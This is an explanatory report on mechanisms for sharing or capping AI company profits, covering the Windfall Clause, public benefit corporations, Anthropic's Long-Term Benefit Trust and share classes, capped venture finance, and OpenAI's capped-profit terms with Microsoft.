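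The size of the effect depends on what investors already expected. Skidelsky argued that the agreement's generous terms had paid Shell and its partners for political risk. Russian companies had found the oil and gas before 1994, so the main danger was that the state would break the agreement. On this view, investors had accepted the risk of a forced sale. Shell's defenders answered that the terms paid for technical and commercial risks. Bamberger (2007), in *In the Wake of Sakhalin II*, concluded that production-sharing agreements had failed to protect existing investors in Russia and so had failed to attract new ones. Stern was less worried, because oil companies had few places left with comparable reserves. Within weeks of the sale, Chevron agreed to explore projects with Gazprom.

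Companies also have a reason to exaggerate how much these rules affect their investment. The Spanish oil company Repsol paused hydrogen projects in Spain in 2024, citing the energy charge, and parliament let the charge lapse soon afterwards. This shows that Repsol had bargaining power, but not that the projects would have been unprofitable with the charge in place. Australian gas producers, by contrast, welcomed the 90% limit on deductions because it gave them some certainty and cost them little.

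Stricter terms at the outset might have made later changes less likely. Rutledge compared the Sakhalin-2 contract with a simpler one that split output equally as soon as the company had recovered its costs. In his central scenario, the simpler contract gave the state 45% more in present value and reduced the company's real return from 16.1% to 13.5%. Oil companies typically required between 12% and 15%, so investors might have accepted the simpler contract. But that range is for oil projects in general, and Sakhalin Energy's chief executive maintained that nobody would have invested in Russia in the 1990s without the terms the company got.

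## The Windfall Clause proposed for AI companies

Resource taxes cause the most conflict when governments tighten them after investors have committed their money. The Windfall Clause is meant to settle the terms earlier, by having AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous future profit while nobody knows which of them, if any, will earn it. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *The Windfall Clause*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

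The phrase comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Cullen O'Keefe began the legal research as an intern at the institute in 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). By the time the report appeared, O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, which was one of its funders.

### A rising share of profit

A company adopting the Windfall Clause would sign a contract with a body that distributes money for the common good. Its annual payment would depend on its pre-tax profit as a percentage of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, so the profit brackets would rise as the world economy grew. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their brackets as an illustration rather than a firm proposal.

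| Profit as a percentage of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

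The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. The clause includes it partly for legal reasons, because a company that has paid small sums for years will find it harder to argue that it never meant the promise to be binding.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't oppose taxing such profits instead, but they expect a national tax to benefit mainly the country that collects it, whereas donations could go anywhere. Their proposal also leaves control of the technology with the company.

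### Why signing is cheap

O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost of the promise at $649 million for a company that, in 2019, saw a 1% chance of earning the profit in the example from 2060 onwards. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. They multiplied each payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting, which is a slightly higher discount rate than the 10% they intended. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either amount.

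The low expected cost also matters legally. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interests, and courts in Delaware, where many large companies are registered, have asked whether donations are reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, even though a payment of $488 billion might not look reasonable. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, and Zuckerberg later made more than $5.3 billion from the options.

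In return, the company might recruit idealistic researchers more easily and face less pressure for harsh taxes or nationalisation. It would get these benefits at once, even though it might never have to pay anything.

The cost rises steeply as a company's prospects improve. If it sees a one-in-ten chance that the same profits will start in ten years, the promise costs about $207 billion today. The companies most likely to owe money therefore have the most reason to refuse, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive.

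### The threshold and today's profits

The clause has a low expected cost because a company is unlikely to earn enough to trigger it, which also means that it does not bind companies with ordinary success. In 2018, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits exceeded 0.1% of world output. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06%. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1%.

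World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at a profit of $120 billion and the 20% rate at $1.2 trillion. The biggest technology companies now fall in the second bracket. Alphabet, which owns the AI developer Google DeepMind, reported a net profit of about $132 billion for 2025, and its pre-tax profit was higher. But payments in this bracket would be very small. A company with a pre-tax profit of $160 billion would owe $400 million, or 0.25% of that profit.

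Companies that do little besides AI are much further away. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). That valuation covers all the company's future profits, yet it is only a quarter more than the $1.2 trillion it would have to earn in a single year to reach the 20% rate. If investors would pay ten times annual profit for a company earning that much, a one-in-eight chance of owning one soon would account for Anthropic's entire price. They evidently think such profits are unlikely or a long way off.

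### Getting out of the promise

A company that earned a windfall would have strong reasons to look for a loophole. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued in 2020 that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for that year alone. Leike admitted making up the numbers, and under the illustrative brackets the company would owe about $2 trillion at today's world output. Lawyers have to draft the contract now, perhaps on a budget of $10 million, and the company could still spend 200,000 times as much to escape it. Leike doubted that courts had ever handled a case in which one side outspent the other by much more than a thousand to one.

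O'Keefe replied that much depends on who would sue. If the contract names one or a few recipients, each has enough at stake to sue, and the contract can make the company pay their legal fees. It can also control where the company is based and how it keeps its accounts, as loan agreements do. O'Keefe preferred to turn the promise into a financial security. Legal spending also probably has diminishing returns, since another billion dollars won't much change how a judge reads a clear formula. That money might, however, pay for bribes or political pressure. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company this powerful could undermine the courts, and they suggest giving recipients access to any AI system that would help the company in litigation.

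A company couldn't escape the clause by moving profit to a subsidiary if the clause counted the whole group's profits. Selling the technology to a company that hasn't signed is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would itself count as profit, so shareholders would lose by selling for less than the technology was worth. That works once a windfall is likely, but an earlier sale could still escape the clause. A technology with a 5% chance of being worth $2 trillion might sell for $100 billion. If the seller had no other profit, it would owe nothing, and the buyer wouldn't be bound by the clause.

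A company can also reduce its profit by spending more. In the 20% bracket, an extra dollar spent on salaries or computing costs shareholders only 80 cents. This is a milder form of the cost inflation that worried critics of the Sakhalin-2 contract.

### The problem of remedies in English law

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, an essay by a law student who stopped work on the subject in 2023, concludes that English courts might offer no adequate remedy if a company broke a Windfall Clause. If the company sold its technology in breach of the contract before earning any windfall, the recipients would have lost only a chance of future money, and courts award nothing for losses they consider too speculative. A judge who finds trillion-dollar profits implausible might therefore award very little.

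A court can sometimes order a company to do what it promised instead of paying damages. But English courts don't do this if the promise is purely a gift, or if keeping it would force the company to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. In those cases, a company about to receive a windfall could either pay the full amount it promised or break the promise and risk having to pay much less in damages.

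Better drafting would help. The recipients could give something in return, so that the promise is no longer a gift. Both sides could agree in advance to have a panel of experts value any loss. The company could also promise shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order delivery of something the recipient can't buy elsewhere. The problem should be smaller after a company has reported its windfall, because a formula then determines the sum it owes.

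The essay also raises a milder concern, about competition law: if many AI companies signed and publicly urged their rivals to join, the British regulator might treat this as an agreement to compete less, which would be void. The essay calls this unlikely but advises companies not to publicise their signatures loudly. Companies that followed this advice would give up much of the goodwill that is supposed to make signing worthwhile.

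### Who would spend the money

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 essay, argues that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' own executives. Without the clause, a founder who owns 10% of a company receives 10% of the profit. If the clause takes half of all profit and the founder decides where that half goes, the founder keeps 5% and directs another 50%. The founder can't spend the directed money on personal luxuries, but someone with strong political or philanthropic aims might prefer this arrangement. Companies might then race harder, because executives would have more to gain from winning and more reason to fear a rival's victory.

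A reader objected that every arrangement sketched in the 2020 report pays the money to bodies outside the company's control. The essay's author replied that no company seemed to have set up a binding trust of this kind, and that executives would probably have a large say in any their company did create. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves suggest letting companies influence the spending to win their agreement. Naming the recipients in the contract would remove most of the problem, especially if every company named the same ones.

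### Would the clause make companies more careful?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to examine whether the promise could change what companies do before any of them earns a windfall. It adapts an earlier model of companies racing to build transformative AI.

Chance gives each company a level of capability. The company then chooses its safety, s, which is the probability that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow development, so the winner is the company with the highest capability minus safety. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning without one is worth 1. Seeing a rival win safely is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much companies mind losing. If all the capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses

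s = Δ ÷ e, or s = 1 if Δ is at least e.

A company with a narrow lead therefore takes fewer precautions, because it can't afford to slow down.

Under the clause, the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Every company, whether it wins or loses, values a donated prize at 1 − d, where d measures how much it dislikes the causes that receive the money. Losing becomes less painful, because part of the rival's prize now goes to something the loser also values. In the formula for s, the clause replaces e with

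e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd).

The following figures assume two companies, a lead of 0.2, an e of 0.5 and a d of 0.3.

| | No clause | 10% pledge | 70% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Value to the leader | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Value to the rival | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

With a 70% pledge, both companies are much better off because the prize survives. But the 2020 brackets take only about 10% of profits from a company whose profits equal 2% of world output, and a pledge of that size barely changes the leader's behaviour.

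In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so each company compares everybody joining with nobody joining. In the paper's main example, two companies that don't yet know who is ahead would both gain by pledging the entire windfall if d is at most about 0.4. Joining becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous, for example because more companies enter it.

Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learned their positions, but their formulas give leaders more reason to withdraw than this suggests. A leader whose advantage is at least e takes full precautions even without the clause, so the clause takes part of its prize and gives it nothing in return. That leader, which is the company that will owe the money, would prefer to have no clause. In the main example, the leader is that far ahead 56% of the time with two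 companies and 24% of the time with five.

The model also assumes that companies can trust each other to pay, which Leike and the English legal analysis dispute. It has a single winner and no renegotiation, and it leaves out competitors that aren't companies, such as governments. It also assumes that companies know exactly how much safety they are buying and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. Requiring all competitors to sign may also increase the risk under competition law. The paper gives a coherent reason why sharing profits might make companies more careful, but no evidence from real companies.

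### What AI companies have promised instead

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause by late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have both discussed sharing their wealth, but *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the companies had not settled how their plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

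Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the price of the November share sale. Unlike a Windfall Clause, these pledges come from individuals, so they cost other shareholders nothing, and they apply whether or not the company ever earns a windfall. They are also not legally binding. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic called them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes.

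The closest successor to the clause is Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund and lets the board add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic put in 846.8 million shares. Those shares were 5% of the total in June but only about 4.7% after the company issued new shares in November. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) points out that Anthropic's larger figure, roughly 20% of shares dedicated to the public good, also includes the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations.

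O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested one version of the clause that pays in shares and another that depends on a company's market value. The fund combines the two but starts at a far lower level of success. The table compares the illustrative brackets with a constant 5% of profit, ignoring tax, at today's world output.

| Yearly profit | Windfall Clause | 5% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
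| $600 billion | $4.8 billion | $30 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | $60 billion |
| $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | $120 billion |

The clause would yield more for the public than a plain 5% stake only if profits exceeded about $1.5 trillion a year. At any level of success that investors now expect, the stake would be worth much more, provided the public receives it.

Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it controls the shares until the fund sells them or gives them away. It has ruled out using them for lobbying or political donations, and says the money might go to established charities or directly to "specific populations". It has not said when payments will begin. The worry about executives controlling the money therefore applies more directly to the fund than to the original clause, which would have given an outside body the right to sue.

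Elon Musk has made a simpler promise, to give one share of SpaceX, which also develops AI, to every child in America in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The children would own their shares directly, but the size of the gift doesn't depend on the company's profit.

Anthropic's fund can grow with the company, but only if the board agrees. The baseline is reportedly the $83 at which Anthropic sold its shares in November, so the board would first consider an increase at about $124.50 a share. At that price, the company would be worth around $2.25 trillion, and the extra 2% of it would be worth around $45 billion.

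## Benefit corporations and caps agreed with investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Its board will decide whether the Public Benefit Fund grows, and Delaware law gives that board more freedom than an ordinary company's directors have. PBC status doesn't limit what investors may earn. Investors agree to caps on their returns by contract. Indie.vc, a fund built on such contracts, stopped making new investments in 2021.

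### The duty to balance

The nonprofit B Lab developed the benefit corporation, whose purpose is to create a general public benefit (Brakman Reiser, *A Tall Order*, 2026). Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, followed in 2013 with its own version, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A Delaware PBC must name at least one specific benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

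Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. The law assigns no weights to these three. A director's decision satisfies the duty if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose an AI company could earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model now instead of testing it for three more months. Well-informed directors could choose either option, and a court would probably uphold their decision. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest, even if the decision affects the share price.

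The duty matters most when someone offers a very high price for the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's offer in 2022 because it was so far above their advisers' valuation, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price, but if they had accepted the offer, the shareholders would still have received the full price.

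PBCs follow ordinary Delaware company law, apart from the extra rules that apply to them. They have no limit on dividends or share prices, and no asset lock like the one on British community interest companies.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Listing therefore makes it much easier to sue. In May 2026, Anthropic was still private and raised money at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), so plaintiffs would have needed shares worth about $19 billion. At the $83 price of its November share sale, the $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares. People harmed by the company can't bring such a suit unless they also own enough shares. Because lawsuits are expensive, the shareholders most likely to sue are probably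 those who think the board gave up too much profit.

The reporting rules are also light. At least every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

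### Easier to adopt and easier to drop

At first, a Delaware company could become a PBC only if the holders of 90% of its shares agreed. Delaware lowered this to two thirds in 2015, and that threshold still appears in Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). Leaving the form also required a two-thirds vote. In 2020 the state removed both special thresholds. A company can now adopt or drop the form under the ordinary rule, which requires a proposal from the board and approval by the holders of a majority of the voting shares, unless its charter sets a higher threshold.

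Delaware's original act also gave shareholders appraisal rights when a company converted to a benefit corporation. A shareholder who objected could ask a court to value their shares and make the company pay that amount in cash, so a company with many objectors could have faced a large bill. The 2020 reform removed this special right as well.

Before the reform, holders of just over a third of the shares could stop a company from giving up benefit corporation status. Now it takes half. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the law still provides if shareholders can abandon the form so easily, and whether its benefits can survive in a publicly traded company. Owners are more willing to accept a commitment they can easily leave, but such a commitment is worth less to the people who rely on it. Landlords in New York's Mitchell-Lama programme had a similar option to leave.

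### Does the form change what companies do?

In *The Future or Fancy?*, the best-known study of investment in PBCs, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) found that venture capital firms did invest in them. Critics had called the form unworkable, or a thin disguise for ordinary profit-seeking. Dorff and colleagues conclude that investors were coming to see PBCs as investments that could earn an acceptable return, and argue that PBC status may have been a secondary factor in venture firms' decisions.

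This suggests that investors did not expect the form to cost them much. If they had expected directors to sacrifice a large part of the profit, the legal form should have been one of the first things they considered. The result is not evidence of how the companies treated their workers, customers or anyone else. Companies choose the form themselves, so even if PBCs were found to behave better, the reason might only be that founders with a social purpose are more likely to choose it.

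Dorff and colleagues predicted that investment in PBCs would stay concentrated in small, new companies for some time. Large AI companies don't fit that prediction. Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion, is a PBC, and OpenAI has become one too. The prediction has held up better outside AI. Few listed companies are PBCs, and Ortutay's examples are all far smaller: the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems.

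Veeva listed its shares in 2013 as an ordinary company and became a benefit corporation in 2021, the year after Delaware made conversion easier by ending the requirement for a two-thirds shareholder vote. Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, held a certification from B Lab, which required certified Delaware companies to become benefit corporations within a few years. In 2017, when the two-thirds requirement still applied, Etsy gave up its certification rather than convert. Both decisions are consistent with the vote having been an obstacle, though investors were also pressing Etsy to cut costs.

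No court appears to have overturned a board's decision for striking the wrong balance. That is weak evidence that boards have behaved well, because the law protects almost any informed decision and lets few people challenge one. *A Strong First Step* (2026), a law review article, defends the form more modestly, arguing that boards that take the duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. If so, the result depends on who sits on the board and who can remove its members.

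xAI shows how little the status can mean if the owners lose interest in it. Musk founded the AI company in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the law. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission to benefit humanity. xAI also announced a $6 billion funding round that month, but investors' demands need not have been the reason, since Anthropic has raised far more as a PBC. The company is now part of Musk's SpaceX, which does not appear to be a benefit corporation either.

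### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic decided early that being a public benefit corporation was not enough. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the law lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public, because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue them. So in 2023 the company created a special share that lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect some of the directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the aim was to commit the company to safety while still allowing investors to profit.

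The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic wanted them to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure its leaders test new models for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary business.

Since its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic has had five classes of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out their rights.

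| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes, with no cap |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, with no cap |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes certain directors | None |
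| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

This structure separates voting power from financial stakes almost completely. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, before counting the underwriters' extra shares, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Their Class N shares carry no general vote. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. A founder who honours the pledge to give away 80% of them will still have about $4 billion in shares at that price and the same say over the Class F share.

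The trust's majority on the seven-member board is not fully secure. The trust alone elects three directors, and the general vote, which the founders control, elects another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but Ortutay reports that this director can't be appointed or removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If the other six split three to three, the deciding vote would belong to someone acceptable to both sides. Gadinis points out that the trust might not be able to remove a majority of the directors.

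The trust can also lose its majority if one of its seats is empty. Before the share sale, the trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of its directors resigned in May 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), the trust had not named a replacement by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie.

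The trustees' control over management is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. The company must tell them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives them time to act through the directors they chose.

The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,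 thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust's strength as a check on Anthropic depends as much on who can weaken it as on its powers. In 2023 Anthropic allowed sufficiently large majorities of shareholders to change those powers without the trustees' consent. It called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Many of them own a great deal of Anthropic stock, so they could gain financially from removing a check on the company. They may also understand its risks better than outside shareholders.

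The balance of power could later shift towards the trust, because the founders' special share lapses if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

None of this has visibly deterred investors. The shares sold above the expected price range, as AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports, and the public and private sales together raised nearly $120 billion. There was no limit on profit, so buyers had little reason to demand a discount. Investors who bought in May at the $965 billion valuation had already gained more than 40%, after allowing for the new shares. Investors also commonly give up votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

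The trust might still change what Anthropic does by choosing directors who would delay a profitable but dangerous model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Competition will make that test harder, and would do so even if the trust controlled every board seat. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's filing describes using AI to speed up AI development as necessary to keep up with rivals, and that the company will not slow down on its own.

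### Shares that the company can buy back

PBC law does not limit investors' returns, but a contract can. A company can issue redeemable shares, which it has the right or the duty to buy back on agreed terms. In revenue-based finance, the company pays the investor a percentage of its sales until the payments reach an agreed total, such as three times the investment.

Bryce Roberts launched Indie.vc in 2015 at the venture capital firm O'Reilly AlphaTech Ventures, for founders who wanted to build profitable companies without repeated rounds of investment. In a later version of its terms, Indie.vc bought a stake and gave the company a period without payments. The company could then buy back most of the stake with a percentage of its revenue. Once it had paid three times the original investment, Indie.vc kept only a tenth of its original stake. The cap applied in full only if the company reached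 that point before the founders sold it or raised ordinary venture capital. Otherwise, Indie.vc kept whatever the company had not yet bought back and could profit from it without limit.

Suppose Indie.vc invests $500,000 for 10% of a company. The company pays nothing in the first year, then pays 5% of its revenue at the end of every year until it has paid $1.5 million. Its revenue is $2 million in the second year.

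| Yearly revenue growth | Payments end after | Investor's yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 years | 15% |
| 30% | 8 years | 23% |
| 100% | 5 years | 30% |

These returns leave out the 1% stake the investor keeps. They are good, but only for companies that survive. The investor also gives up most of the gain from the best company. If the fastest-growing one is worth $80 million after five years, an ordinary 10% stake would be worth $8 million. The capped investor has received $1.5 million and still owns shares worth $800,000.

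A 3x cap on every deal made the CFA Institute's stylised venture portfolio lose money, so a fund with this cap needs fewer of its companies to fail. If every company either repays 3x or fails completely, a third must repay for the fund to recover its money. About 62% must repay for the fund to earn 8% a year if the money comes back after eight years.

Because the payments depend on revenue, a company can't avoid them by raising its costs, as it could if the investor received a share of profit. It might still avoid them by selling through a related company outside the agreement, so the contract has to define whose revenue counts. The investor also has less reason to press for a sale of the company, because it can get money out through the payments instead. This is probably the clearest way such a cap could change conduct. But founders who sought out Indie.vc already wanted to stay independent,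 so their later choices are weak evidence of the contract's effect.

Indie.vc backed roughly 40 companies, and Roberts reported that their revenue had grown quickly. But a fund's return depends on how many companies complete their payments. In the example, a company with a growth rate of 30% takes eight years to do that, so six years after the launch it was too early to judge the model by its final returns.

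In March 2021 Roberts announced that Indie.vc would make no new investments. Companies had been willing to accept capped money, but he wrote that he had not found enough enthusiasm among institutional investors when he tried to expand the fund. These institutions, such as endowments and pension funds, supply most of the money that venture funds invest. Venture capital was booming, so they could choose other funds that offered uncapped gains. The cap may have put them off, but so may the fund's short record and unfamiliar contract.

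A company can also buy out investors without having agreed a cap. Buffer, which makes software for scheduling social media posts, spent $3.3 million in 2018 buying out its main venture capital investor and some others. Its chief executive, Joel Gascoigne, wanted steady, profitable growth rather than the rapid expansion that venture investors usually want. But the investors Buffer bought out had to agree to sell, whereas a redemption clause settles the terms years earlier, when neither side knows how much the shares will be worth.

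Capped finance of this kind suits a company that already has customers and needs a modest sum. Profit margins matter too, because paying 5% of revenue takes an eighth of the profit of a software company with a 40% margin, but half the profit of a shop with a 10% margin. Capped finance is a poor fit for a company that must spend heavily for years before it sells anything, because the company has no revenue to share and a high risk of never having any. Investors in such a company will usually want a much higher multiple or no cap at all.

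## OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI had to spend heavily for years before it had much to sell, so it offered its first outside investors a cap of 100x, far higher than Indie.vc's 3x. In October 2025, when those investors' paper gains may already have reached 100x, OpenAI removed its caps and gave investors ordinary shares.

### The terms of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and other backers wanted a financial return on sums of that size. So the nonprofit created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn a share of future profits up to a limit.

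OpenAI agreed a separate cap on returns in advance with each investor, according to its announcement. It set the cap at 100x for the first round, "commensurate with the risks in front of us", and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits, apparently for new investors. Everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Like the Windfall Clause, the caps would matter mainly after an extreme success.

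The caps determined only who would get the money. Under separate terms, the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and everyone who bought in signed a statement that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake, and those directors could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. OpenAI could have adopted all these rules without capping returns, or capped returns and let investors elect the board.

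Investors had no vote on management, but Microsoft had a veto over the largest decisions. Documents from a later lawsuit against OpenAI, reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire, show that changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners and mergers needed the approval of partners who had supplied most of the capital. Microsoft had supplied 85% of it in 2019. A Microsoft executive testified that its share was 98% at one point and that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval (GeekWire). Even so, OpenAI could not change its structure without the consent of its largest investor.

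### Microsoft's $92 billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, committed up to $2 billion more in 2021 and added $10 billion in 2023. In a July 2019 email, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the first cap was larger than 90% of public companies, so she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

Even so, Microsoft's cap must have been well below 100x. At 100x, its first $1 billion alone could have returned $100 billion, more than the $92 billion it later expected from all $13 billion. That expected return, about seven times the investment, appeared in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported when the figure came out in court. OpenAI's contracts called such a figure a target redemption amount. The nonprofit would receive what remained only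 after every investor had reached theirs.

The target was set to rise over time. The Economist had reported in 2023 that OpenAI's caps would increase by 20% a year from 2025, and a footnote in the memo confirmed this for Microsoft (GeekWire). The following figures leave out a further adjustment for inflation.

| Number of 20% increases | Microsoft's maximum | Multiple of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
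| 0 | $92 billion | 7.1x |
| 1 | $110 billion | 8.5x |
| 2 | $132 billion | 10.2x |
| 3 | $159 billion | 12.2x |
| 4 | $191 billion | 14.7x |
| 10 | $570 billion | 43.8x |

The increases made the cap work less like a fixed multiple and more like a limit on annual returns, similar to the 17.5% threshold in the Sakhalin-2 contract. If Microsoft had invested everything in 2023 and received a fixed 7.1x ten years later, it would have earned about 22% a year. With eight increases, it could have received about 30x, or 41% a year. However long it waited, the cap would have allowed it more than 20% a year. This largely removed the incentive that a fixed multiple gives investors to seek early payment.

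Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the terms by pointing to the risk. When a lawyer said in court that $92 billion was not bad, Nadella replied that the lawyer should also write down "zero" or "negative".

*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) gives the fullest account of everyone else's claims, drawn from the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for the plaintiff, Elon Musk. Schizer said that under the 2023 terms OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion before all the investors reached their limits. The nonprofit held $6.08 billion of these claims, 100 times the $60.8 million value of the intellectual property it gave in return. Its share was 2.2% of the total, compared with 33% for Microsoft.

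Schizer thought the split raised questions about whether the deal protected the nonprofit. The 2.2% figure understates what the nonprofit stood to get, because it would also have received everything beyond $275 billion. But the yearly increases reduced that remainder. If they applied to every claim, four years of increases would have raised total claims from $275 billion to $570 billion.

The 100x cap covered very little of this. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the capital in 2019, the other partners had put in about $176 million. At 100x, they could have received at most $17.6 billion, or 6% of the total.

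Microsoft could also earn money from OpenAI that was not subject to the cap on its investment return. Hood expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, would far exceed any capped return. Like the owners of the New York nursing home, Microsoft was both a backer and a supplier, though there is no evidence that it overcharged OpenAI. An investor that sells a company its most important input still gains from the company's growth after its investment return reaches the cap.

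### When the caps began to bind

As in the earlier worked example, dilution raises the valuation at which investors reach a 100x return. The table shows results for two assumed valuations of OpenAI in the first round, $1 billion and $3 billion.

| First-round valuation | No dilution | Stake diluted by half | Stake diluted by three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion | $400 billion |
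| $3 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion | $1,200 billion |

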